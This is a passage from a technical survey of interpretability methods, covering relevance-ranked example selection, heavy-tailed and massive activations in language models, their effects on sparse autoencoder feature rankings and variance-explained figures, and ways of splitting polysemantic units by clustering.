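To select examples, the researchers add up the channel's credit over all positions i in an image, instead of its activations:

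by activation: Σ z_i(x)

by relevance: Σ R_i(x | y)

where y is the output that the researcher wants to explain, such as the class "safe". The two rankings differ because relevance also depends on what later layers do with the activation. Suppose a channel has activation 10 on one image, where later layers multiply it by 0.1, and activation 4 on another, where they multiply it by 2. The first image ranks higher by activation, but the second ranks higher by relevance, at 8 against 1.

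Achtibat and colleagues investigated how the network VGG-16 classified a photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. Several channels contributed to the answer "safe" by responding to the watermark. The images that activated these channels most suggested that the channels detect white strokes. The images on which the channels were most relevant to the network's output showed white strokes in written characters. A researcher can use the first set of images to learn what the channels respond to, and the second to learn what the network mainly uses them for.

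Because relevance depends on the output, one channel can have a separate set of examples for each class. Channel 361 detected watermarks, which the network had learned to use as evidence for safes, whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel detected whiskers for pumas and threads for spider webs. The researchers conclude that deleting the channel could harm the network's legitimate uses of it. A single list of top activations would have mixed these uses or left some out.

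A channel can even activate strongly on images of a class while lowering the score for that class. Four channels in a later layer of VGG-16 all fire on buttons and keys. On images of laptops, the two that represent round buttons lowered the score for "laptop", and one that represents keyboard layouts raised it. On remote controls, these effects were nearly reversed. The fourth channel fired on both classes but had little or no relevance for either.

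Like ranking by activation, ranking by relevance keeps only the top images, so it can also miss a unit's minor uses. It omits images where the unit strongly opposes the output, unless the researcher also looks at the bottom of the list. The ranking is only as reliable as the attribution method used to compute relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people. Participants judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier, and each type of explanation was tested with 25 people. Those who saw relevance maps and example images were right 89% of the time when the border mattered and 73% of the time when it didn't. The next best method, Grad-CAM, reached 75% and 53%. The other groups saw only heatmaps, so the experiment supports the combined method but can't show whether examples ranked by relevance are better than examples ranked by activation.

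### Labels from a wider range of examples

Including weaker examples makes a written label broader, which is not always an improvement. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the examples a language model uses to explain a feature. Explanations based on only the top examples were often concise and specific but failed to cover the feature's other firings. Those based on random firings covered more kinds of example but sometimes captured the strongest less well. Those based on examples from every tenth of the activation range could be too broad to be meaningful.

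Researchers now often show examples from the whole range of activation strengths. *DECODE* (2026), a tool for finding out why automatic explanations fail, divides a feature's activating examples into four groups by strength and takes five from each. A user can then see whether a label fits the strongest five but not the weakest. But all twenty examples activate the feature, so a user can't tell from them whether the label also fits texts that don't activate it.

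*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of a label that is too broad. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, described one feature as responding to web development instructions. When the researchers generated texts to fit this description, the feature did not fire. Their own method described it as responding to the programming language Dart, and texts written to fit that description activated it strongly. The researchers chose this case to show their method's strengths, so it does not indicate how many labels in the catalogue are too broad.

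Labels can also suggest differences that are hard to find in the features' behaviour. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines five features from one SAE whose descriptions all broadly concern coffee. The researchers chose a group of words to fit each description and expected each feature to fire most on its own group. Instead, all five features fired on every group, with no clear preference. Words in a list lack the context of ordinary text, so the features might still differ in real sentences.

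A test of a label is much weaker if it uses the same top examples that suggested the label. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) named features such as "landing gear" from the 50 image patches that activated each one most, then removed each feature on those same patches to see whether the classifier's predictions changed. This can show that a feature affects the predictions where it is strongest. Finding out whether it also affects them elsewhere, or does something different there, would require removing it on patches that activate it moderately as well.

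## What do heavy-tailed activations do to a summary?

If a unit's activations are heavy-tailed, a handful of examples can determine its mean, its variance and its correlation with other units, even when the researcher pools every example. The number of examples this takes depends on how quickly large values become rare.

### The tail index

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Its smallest value is m, and the probability that a value exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where a is the tail index. Values above 100 are 100 times as rare as values above 10 if a is 2, but only about 16 times as rare if a is 1.2.

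The top fraction p of the values begins at t = m · p^(−1/a). For a above 1, the average of all values is m · a/(a − 1), and the average of the values above t is t · a/(a − 1). The top fraction's share of the total is therefore

p · t/m = p^(1 − 1/a)

The largest 1% of values make up 10% of the total when a is 2 and about 46% when a is 1.2. For the absolute values of normally distributed data, that share is 3.6%.

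If the probability that an activation exceeds a large value x falls in proportion to x^(-a), the largest of n activations grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/a). Making the dataset 100 times as large then multiplies the maximum by about 10 if a is 2, and by about 46 if a is 1.2. For normally distributed activations, increasing n from 100 to 10,000 raises the maximum by only about 50%.

| Tail index | Share of the total in the top 1% | Extra data needed to halve the error of the mean | Average number of values above half the maximum |
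|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 4 times | 8 |
| 2 | 10% | just over 4 times | 4 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 8 times | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 46% | 64 times | 2.3 |

When a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite. A researcher can still calculate a variance from a sample, but it keeps growing as the sample grows. When a is 1.2, a sample 100 times larger has a variance about 22 times larger. The inequality that Binder and colleagues use doesn't help either, because the number of examples it requires is proportional to the square of the span, and when a is 2 the square of the span grows as fast as the dataset.

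A single extreme example can also create a correlation between two units. If the units vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 on 99 inputs, and both output 50 on one more input, their correlation rises from about 0 to 0.96. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, rises by about 0.03.

The last column of the table matters for cutoffs set at half of the maximum, like the one in *DeepCpG*. With a Pareto tail and a = 2, such a cutoff keeps four examples on average, whether the dataset has a thousand or a million. With an exponential distribution, which has a lighter tail, it keeps an average of about 28 examples out of 1,000 and 280 out of 100,000.

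Rescaling activations to a range of 0 to 10 causes a similar problem. In a million firings with a = 2, the maximum is typically about 1,200 times the smallest value. After rescaling and rounding, fewer than 3 firings in 10,000 are above 0, so a language model that reads the rounded numbers can hardly tell ordinary firings from cases where the unit doesn't fire.

A researcher can estimate a by taking the values above some cutoff, dividing each by the cutoff, and averaging the logarithms. For a Pareto tail, this average is 1/a. If the values above 10 are 11, 14, 20 and 40, the average is 0.63 and a is about 1.6, though four values are far too few for a reliable estimate.

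### Measured tails of neurons and SAE features

Published measurements mostly use kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is about 3 for a normal distribution and higher for heavier tails (*From Attention to Activation*, 2024). It is infinite for a Pareto distribution with a of 4 or less, so the measured value depends on the sample size. Kurtosis also rises when a unit fires rarely. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, always at the same strength, has a kurtosis of about 1,000.

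Most neurons in GPT-2 do not have heavy-tailed activations. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens to compare neurons across models trained from five random starting points. In one medium-sized model, they found that 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons were "universal", meaning that they had a close counterpart in the other models. The input to these neurons is usually negative and occasionally very positive, which gives it very high kurtosis. The other neurons typically have a kurtosis of about 3. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) also reports nearly normal activations for GPT-2, with a kurtosis of 3.7 on film reviews and 3.9 on encyclopaedia entries.

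*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a weak link between heavy tails and interpretability for SAE features. The correlation of interpretability scores with kurtosis is 0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table, and the correlation with skew is about 0.2 in both. The paper's proposed explanation is that interference from many other features should add up to roughly normal noise, so a direction that carries a real feature should have a heavier tail than that noise.

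A single tail index may not describe an SAE feature well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) mentions that a feature's activations often have several peaks, especially in early layers.

Heavy tails also occur across features, which affects any average over a whole SAE. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked features by their mean squared activation. In the middle of the ranking, this value falls roughly as a power law with an exponent between −1.03 and −1.27, so the feature at rank 1,000 has less than a tenth of the value at rank 100. The value falls faster near the bottom.

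### Massive activations

The most extreme values in language models are in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B the largest value is about 2,600 and the median size is 0.2. A short text produces about 40,000 values in a layer, and at most four of them are massive.

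The extreme activations always occur in the same places within a given model. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at words such as "and" and "of". They appear suddenly in an early layer, stay nearly constant through the middle layers, and shrink in the last few.

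Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this happens in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add huge values to a few dimensions. Later blocks add much smaller amounts, so the values persist until blocks near the end add their opposites. In LLaMA2-7B, the early block computes approximately

λ · (s · h)²

for each affected dimension, where h is the token's normalised input, s is a fixed direction, and λ is very large. The affected dimensions have nearly the same s, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a simpler trigger. In each model, one fixed dimension of the block's input controls whether massive activations appear, depending on whether its value passes a certain level.

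Massive activations barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141, while a value of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. One reason is that the first token cannot receive information from any other token, so its state is the same in every text that begins with it. Normalisation then removes most of the remaining variation by rescaling each token's vector of values to a fixed length before each block. If two values are 2,557 and −1,507 and the other 4,094 have a typical size of 0.5, the others together have only about 1% of the full vector's length, so the block receives nearly the same input whatever the text.

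Models use this constant input to create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention in LLaMA2-7B concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, starting in the layer after those activations appear. But the two are separable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either the massive activations or the sinks by changing the architecture or the training, without making the model worse at predicting text.

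A model trained with the constants depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set them to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the values being large, but not on how they vary from text to text.

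A summary of dimension 1415 would therefore be misleading. Its strongest examples would all be first tokens, full stops and line breaks, ranked by variation that hardly affects the model. The dimension's average over a text would mostly reflect the text's length. Two tokens with values of 2,557 together add about 51 to the mean of a 100-token text but only about 5 to the mean of a 1,000-token text.

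### Dimensions that dominate cosine similarity

Large values in a few dimensions also distort comparisons between activations. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both vectors' lengths. Suppose the activations for two tokens both have a value of 100 in one dimension and unrelated values of typical size 1 in the other 767. Their similarity is about 10,000/10,767, or 0.93, although they agree in only one of 768 dimensions.

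Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each dimension contributes to the average similarity between random pairs of tokens. In two layers of XLNet, a language model, one dimension accounted for more than 99% of that similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions accounted for 97%. These "rogue dimensions" respond especially to full stops and to the first position in the input.

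To check whether the top dimension changes the order of the similarities rather than just raising them all equally, the researchers removed it and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining dimensions could explain. Those dimensions explained 2.8% in the last layer of XLNet, 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT, and 99.8% in Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Clustering a unit's examples by cosine similarity in layers like these two from XLNet and BERT therefore groups them largely by one dimension.

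When the researchers set single dimensions to zero in the last four layers, the dimensions that dominated similarity were not those that most affected the model's predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions changed the predictions very little. Massive activations in an early layer, however, are essential. The size of a value therefore does not by itself indicate how much the model depends on it.

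Standardising, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, brought similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in almost all layers. Replacing values with their ranks also helped, though often less. Subtracting only the mean did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions also have exceptionally high variance there. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), which covers nineteen text encoders, likewise reports that measures based on ranks or absolute differences beat cosine similarity where a few dimensions dominate. Removing those dimensions showed that they caused the gap.

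### Rankings of important SAE features

If researchers train an SAE on activations like these, its most important features may depend on the random seed. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several SAEs on the middle layer of each of ten language models, changing only the seed. They ranked features by how much the model's loss increased when they set the feature to zero. They counted a feature as matched if a feature from another run had a similar direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

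In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In five of the models, these averages ranged from 43.5 to 48 for the top features and from 19 to 27 for the random ones. This is surprising, because a feature that matters to the model should be easier to find again.

Massive activations are so large that the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models. One SAE feature that points along PC1 could represent this component, but so could several features that point partly along it, if their other parts cancel out. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many such combinations reconstruct it perfectly.

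Suppose the activation is (100, 0), where the first number is the PC1 component. Two features that point 60 degrees to either side of PC1, each with activation 100, give

100 · (0.5, 0.87) + 100 · (0.5, −0.87) = (100, 0)

Another run may use a different angle or, in a space with thousands of dimensions, lean in a different direction. If a researcher sets the first feature to zero, the result is (50, −87), which has only half of the original PC1 component and a sideways component of −87 that the original activation didn't have. The feature looks important because removing it breaks the cancellation.

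To test this, the researchers removed only the part of each top-50 feature that is perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In the four models they highlight, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. Each model also had between 38 and 106 features at intermediate angles to PC1, about 1% of the features that ever fire. At most 2.6% of these intermediate-angle features had a match in another run.

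The problem is concentrated at the top of the ranking, which is the part researchers usually want. Across all features, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19.

The result also depends on how the researcher removes a feature. Replacing activations with the feature's average gave nearly the same low match rates as setting them to zero. The researchers also tried replacing only nonzero activations, each with a nonzero activation of the same feature from elsewhere. In GPT-2, this raised the match rate of the top 50 from 5.5% to 83% without changing the SAE. In Pythia-1.4B, the rate was still only 27.5%.

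### Variance explained

PC1 also distorts the standard measure of how well an SAE reconstructs activations, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and μ the mean activation, then

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

The error has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras their squares add. Call the two sums of squared errors E₁ and E₂, and split the total variance V into V₁ and V₂ in the same way. Then

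FVU_total = (E₁ + E₂)/V = (V₁/V) · (E₁/V₁) + (V₂/V) · (E₂/V₂)

V₁/V is PC1's share of the variance, w₁. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content", which gives

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the content error is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported total error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 99.888%. An SAE that leaves 33% of the content variance unexplained therefore has a total FVU of 0.00112 × 0.33, or 0.037%, and a researcher can report that it explains 99.96% of the variance. By the formula, the content error should be about 893 times the total error, and the measured ratio is 891.5.

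| Model | Variance along PC1 | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, content | All features with a match | Top 50 with a match | Top 50 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
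| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The 99.96% figure is correct for total variance, but most of that variance comes from a component that the model treats nearly as a constant. The figure gives almost no information about the rest of the variance.

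Three of the ten models do not have the ranking problem. In the two Gemma-2 models, the top 50 features have matches more often than other features do, and in Pythia-70M they have matches about as often. Even in these three models, the total understates the content error by a factor of three to five. The ranking problem can also disappear at individual layers of a model. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features have a match.

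Among published SAEs, how much total error understates content error depends on preprocessing. The median ratio of content error to total error is 2.1 for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs of McDougall and colleagues, and at most 1.05 for three other collections. For Qwen Scope, the ratio is 98.8 on all tokens, but about 1.03 without the 0.8% of tokens that have extreme values. Qwen Scope's developers also excluded these tokens from training.

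### The proposed correction

Delisle and Tan propose removing the PC1 component from each activation, training the SAE on the remainder, and adding the component back to the reconstruction before it returns to the language model. They call this a bypass. In the seven affected models, 4% to 39.5% of the top-50 features had a match without the bypass, and 73% to 99.5% had one with it.

The bypass also improved the reconstructions. Content error fell by about a third (33.9%) in Qwen-2.5-7B, while the other models tested saw smaller drops of between 0.8% and 4.9%. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.065 with the bypass and 0.115 without it, a 44% smaller increase. At tokens with massive activations, an ordinary SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features on directions related to PC1, leaving about one for everything else. The bypass adds one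 extra number per token, but most of the gain remained when the SAE used one fewer feature to compensate.

For an existing SAE, they suggest leaving out of the ranking any feature that points even slightly along PC1. This excludes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features that fire, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 have a match. A third option is to penalise large activations during training. Two features that are each 60 degrees from a direction need a total activation of 200 to produce what one feature aligned with it produces with 100, so the penalty favours the aligned feature. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the match rate of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

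The corrected rankings also select features that are more useful. The researchers edited five of the top 50 features to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject changed. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they left out PC1-related features, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. Written explanations of the top 100 features also predicted firing better in five of eight models, but clearly worse in Llama-3.1-8B. The correction did not make SAEs more reproducible overall, since 44% to 68% of all features have a match after it, about the same as before.

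### Constant offsets and unused features

A dimension that is large on every input has no heavy tail, but it can prevent an SAE from learning most of its features. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many models. Almost every feature was in use on GPT-2, but 72% never fired on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Such "dead" features have no activating examples, so there is nothing to summarise.

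Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature that starts training with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension receives +10 from it on every input, so it always fires. With a weight of −0.01, it receives −10 and never fires, so it gets no training signal that could change its weights.

The researchers measure the severity of the problem by γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the list of standard deviations. If the varying part is normally distributed, the share of features that no input can activate before training is

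Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. This gives practically zero for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5, and 39% for γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. More features die if the SAE keeps only the k strongest on each input, because the same ones always win. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first kind of death and 0.89 with the second. The formula sometimes predicts too many dead features because real activations can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and a rare large value may activate a feature that would otherwise stay silent.

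Subtracting the mean activation before training reduced the initial share of dead features on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. But subtracting the mean does not solve the problem Delisle and Tan describe, and they had already done so in their experiments. If a dimension is 3,000 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, its mean is 30, and subtracting it leaves values of 2,970 and −30.

### Remedies and what they discard

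For a single list of activations, the usual remedy is to use a statistic that is less sensitive to large values. The table shows the effect on a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.2.

| Statistic | Result | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | Nothing, but it settles very slowly |
| Mean without the top 1% | 3.2 | The examples that hold 46% of the total |
| Exponential of the mean logarithm | 2.3 | Additivity, and any zero or negative values |
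| Median | 1.8 | How large the values above the middle are |

The lower three settle much faster than the mean, but they measure different things. If a unit's effect on the output is proportional to its activation, the mean of 6 is the right measure of its average effect, and removing 1% of the examples nearly halves that mean. On a log scale, a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. A researcher who uses log(1 + x) to allow for zeros also has to choose a scale for the activations, because the result depends on whether typical values are far above or far below 1.

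The easiest remedy for massive activations is to leave out the first token. Delisle and Tan found that this lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The share remains at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 92% in Pythia-1.4B, because other tokens also have massive activations. Even in Llama, this works only if the text begins with the model's special start token. Otherwise, PC1 still accounts for 91% of the variance after the first token is left out. In GPT-2, leaving out the first position when calculating importance raised the match rate of the top 50 from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

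Trimming by size does not require knowing where the large values occur. The researchers trained SAEs after removing tokens whose activations were more than ten times the median length. On the remaining tokens, the GPT-2 SAE was slightly better than the standard one. But on all tokens its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, so it did worse than predicting the mean activation for every token. Trimming is safe only if nobody later applies the summary or the SAE to the excluded tokens.

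Whitening rescales the principal directions to make their variances more nearly equal. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the content error by 39%, slightly more than the bypass did with the same number of coefficients, but raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE. It also gives more weight to directions that contain mostly noise.

Removing the dominant direction (PC1) keeps every token and discards one number from each, its component along that direction. This is reasonable for an analysis but harms the model. Setting the component to its average everywhere raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61 and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.58 to 8.44. The bypass avoids this damage by adding the component back.

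### When rare large values are the unit's function

All of these remedies can remove what a researcher is looking for. The heavy-tailed neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in several independently trained models usually have clear interpretations. One fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical texts. If the medical neuron fires on 1% of tokens, neither its median activation nor a mean without the top 1% would show its function. The same applies to capital gain in Okeson and colleagues' income model, where it has large effects for a minority of people.

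*CRANE* (2026) uses heavy tails to find important neurons. It computes each neuron's relevance to the output on many texts in a language, then selects neurons whose relevance has an unusually high kurtosis in that language compared with other languages. The reasoning is that a neuron the model needs for a language tends to have a few very large effects in that language. But a neuron with a few huge values at first tokens would also have a high kurtosis, so the comparison between languages is essential.

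Replacing values with averages helps distinguish the two cases. If the large values are a constant that the model relies on, as in LLaMA2-7B, setting them to zero harms the model but setting them to their average does not. For the medical neuron, replacing its values with an average over all tokens would erase the difference between medical and other texts. The average also has to be specific enough to preserve what the model uses. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component of Llama-3.1-8B with its average at the same token position, the loss stayed at 2.60, so on these texts the loss did not depend on anything in that component beyond what position determines. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same replacement raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44. The component there depends on more than position, so a summary that left it out would omit something the model uses.

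## What happens when a unit responds to several unrelated things?

The examples that activate a polysemantic unit are a mixture of different kinds. If a share p of them are of kind A and the rest are of kind B, then

average over all examples = p · (average over A) + (1 − p) · (average over B)

This holds for activations, attribution maps and embeddings. Many combinations of the three values on the right give the same total, so a researcher can't work out what the two kinds were from the pooled average alone and has to separate the examples before pooling them.

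### A unit with two kinds of input

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 inputs in a probe dataset. Half are of kind A and activate it at 10 on average, and half are of kind B and activate it at 6 on average. Within each kind, the activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Kind B accounts for half of the firings but 37.5% of the total activation (3,000 of 8,000).

The top 20 examples are practically certain to be all A. The twentieth strongest A input scores about 11.75, so a B input would have to score 5.75 standard deviations above the B mean to reach the top 20. The chance that any of the 500 B inputs does is about 3 in a million. The strongest B input typically scores about 9 and ranks around 420th. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50 is a real case of this kind, with snow scenes at high activations and dogs at lower ones.

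Other pooling rules fail in different ways. The attributions in the table are for a case where A inputs activate the unit entirely through one part of the input and B inputs entirely through another.

| Pooling rule | Result | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 A, no B | The unit detects A |
| Mean activation | 8 | It usually fires at about 8 (only 6% of inputs are between 7.5 and 8.5) |
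| Cutoff at half the maximum | About 500 A and 150 B | It detects A, with some noise |
| Mean attribution | 5 for one part, 3 for the other | It combines both parts |
| 20 random firings | About 10 of each | Whatever single phrase covers both |

The label "A" would also pass the common test of trying the unit on new examples of A. If the unit fires on every A input, the label has a precision of 100%, and a researcher who runs only this test will find nothing wrong. The problem appears only in the recall, which is 50%.

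The mix of selected examples also depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff. B makes up 0.2% of the inputs with activations above 9, 2% of those above 8, 14% above 7, and a third above 6. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) criticise hard cutoffs because a slight change can alter which examples are selected and seem to change the unit's meaning. They propose weighting images by exp(β·s) instead, where s is the activation and β sets how strongly the weights favour high activations. The selection then changes smoothly, but this wouldn't help much with B. If β is 1, all the B inputs together have e⁻⁴, or about 2%, of the weight of the A inputs.

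### Averages of embeddings

Suppose a researcher labels the unit by converting each example into an embedding, averaging the embeddings, and choosing the caption whose embedding is closest to the average. In a simplified space with two dimensions, let every A example be at (1, 0) and every B example at (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each kind of example. A caption at (0.71, 0.71) has a similarity of 1 with the average, so the researcher chooses it. For the cat and car neuron, that caption might be "a cat in a car", even if none of the images show one.

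Weighting by activation moves the average to (0.625, 0.375). Its similarity rises to 0.86 with A and falls to 0.51 with B, but the caption in between still has the highest similarity, 0.97.

A researcher could tell from the length of the average that the examples differ. If all the examples had the same embedding, of length 1, the average would also have length 1, but here the unweighted average has length 0.71. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this evidence is lost when the researcher compares the average with captions.

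### Splitting before pooling

TF-MoDISco clusters stretches of DNA before averaging them, and several methods do something similar for units or whole models. They differ mainly in what they cluster.

Global Attribution Mapping clusters attributions. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, designed it to explain a model's predictions, but it could equally be applied to a unit's activation. They drop the signs of each attribution list, rescale the list to add up to 1, and compare lists by how they rank the parts of the input. One of their two distances between lists σ and π is

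Σ wᵢwⱼ, with wᵢ = σᵢ · πᵢ

where the sum runs over the pairs of parts that the two lists rank in opposite orders. The k-medoids algorithm then chooses K of the lists as centres and assigns every other list to the nearest one. Each group's summary is therefore the explanation of a real example and can't be a blend of two kinds. As a starting point for K, the researchers suggest the silhouette score, which compares how close examples are to their own group and to the nearest other group.

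They tested the method on artificial data with two features, where only feature A was informative for half of the examples and only feature B for the other half. The method found a group of 953 examples in which A received 93% of the credit, and a group of 1,047 in which B received 95%. When A was the informative feature for 75% of the examples, its group contained 72%. These attributions came from LIME, which fits a simple model around each example. With integrated gradients, the group for A contained 610 of 2,000 examples, which matches neither the even split nor the 75% split, and the group sizes varied greatly with the baseline input. Errors in the attributions can thus carry over into the groups.

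The distance formula also has a weakness when the kinds of input are unrelated. Each weight is a product, so a part counts only if it has credit in both lists. The lists (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) are 0.058 apart. The lists (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) differ much more, but their distance is only 0.002, and the distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero. If A and B activate a unit through entirely different parts of the input, the distance between their explanations is zero, as if they were identical.

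In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) clusters a neuron's inputs after multiplying each one by its weight. If a neuron receives the numbers h = (h₁, h₂, ...) and has weights w = (w₁, w₂, ...), the neuron embedding is (h₁w₁, h₂w₂, ...). These products add up to the neuron's activation before the offset and the nonlinear function. Multiplying by the weights removes information that doesn't affect the neuron. Suppose w is (1, 1, 0) and two texts produce the inputs (5, 0, 9) and (0, 5, 9). These inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.76, entirely because of the third entry, which has a weight of 0. The neuron embeddings are (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0), with a similarity of 0.

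Foote's algorithm keeps merging the closest groups until the remaining ones are more than 0.5 apart, so the number of groups depends on the data and on this threshold. For GPT-2 small, the median distance was 0.21 within groups and 0.73 between them, compared with 0.31 and 0.63 when Foote clustered the unweighted lists. But Foote measured each pair of distances in the same representation used to form the groups, so they show that the groups are compact but not whether they correspond to different meanings.

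In one of Foote's neurons, one type of example outnumbers another by almost 50 to 1. Someone who read 20 randomly chosen examples from this neuron would have about a two-in-three chance of missing the rarer type.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) assume that each meaning reaches a neuron through its own circuit, a set of neurons in earlier layers. For each of the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly, they compute how much each neuron in the layer below contributed, as Bağcı and colleagues do. They then use k-means to divide these lists of contributions into a fixed number of groups, each represented by its average. They use two groups in their main experiments and also tried three, four and five.

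To evaluate the groups, they cropped each image to the part the neuron responded to and measured the similarity of the crops using CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions. PURE separated the crops better than clustering by the layer's activations, which also reflect objects that don't affect the neuron. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons they studied benefited much more than the others. One neuron's images split neatly into lipsticks and boars. Neuron 1177 seems to have three meanings, so two groups didn't fully separate them.

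In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) cluster texts by meaning. They take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the 1% with the highest average activation, convert them into sentence embeddings, and use k-means to form five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each group. To test a description, they generate texts that fit it and calculate the AUC, the probability that such a text activates the neuron more than a control text does (0.5 would be chance).

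In GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions of a neuron had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that writes only one. However, choosing the best of five gives an advantage even if the descriptions are poor. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating excerpts with random sentences, the best of five still reached 0.68. The average over all five real descriptions was 0.65. So PRISM usually finds at least one good description, but its typical description is about as accurate as the single label it is meant to replace.

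*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters statements about the neuron. GPT-4o writes several explanations from the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". The HDBSCAN algorithm groups these conditions by finding dense regions among their embeddings, so nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites one explanation per group up to five times to better predict the neuron's activations.

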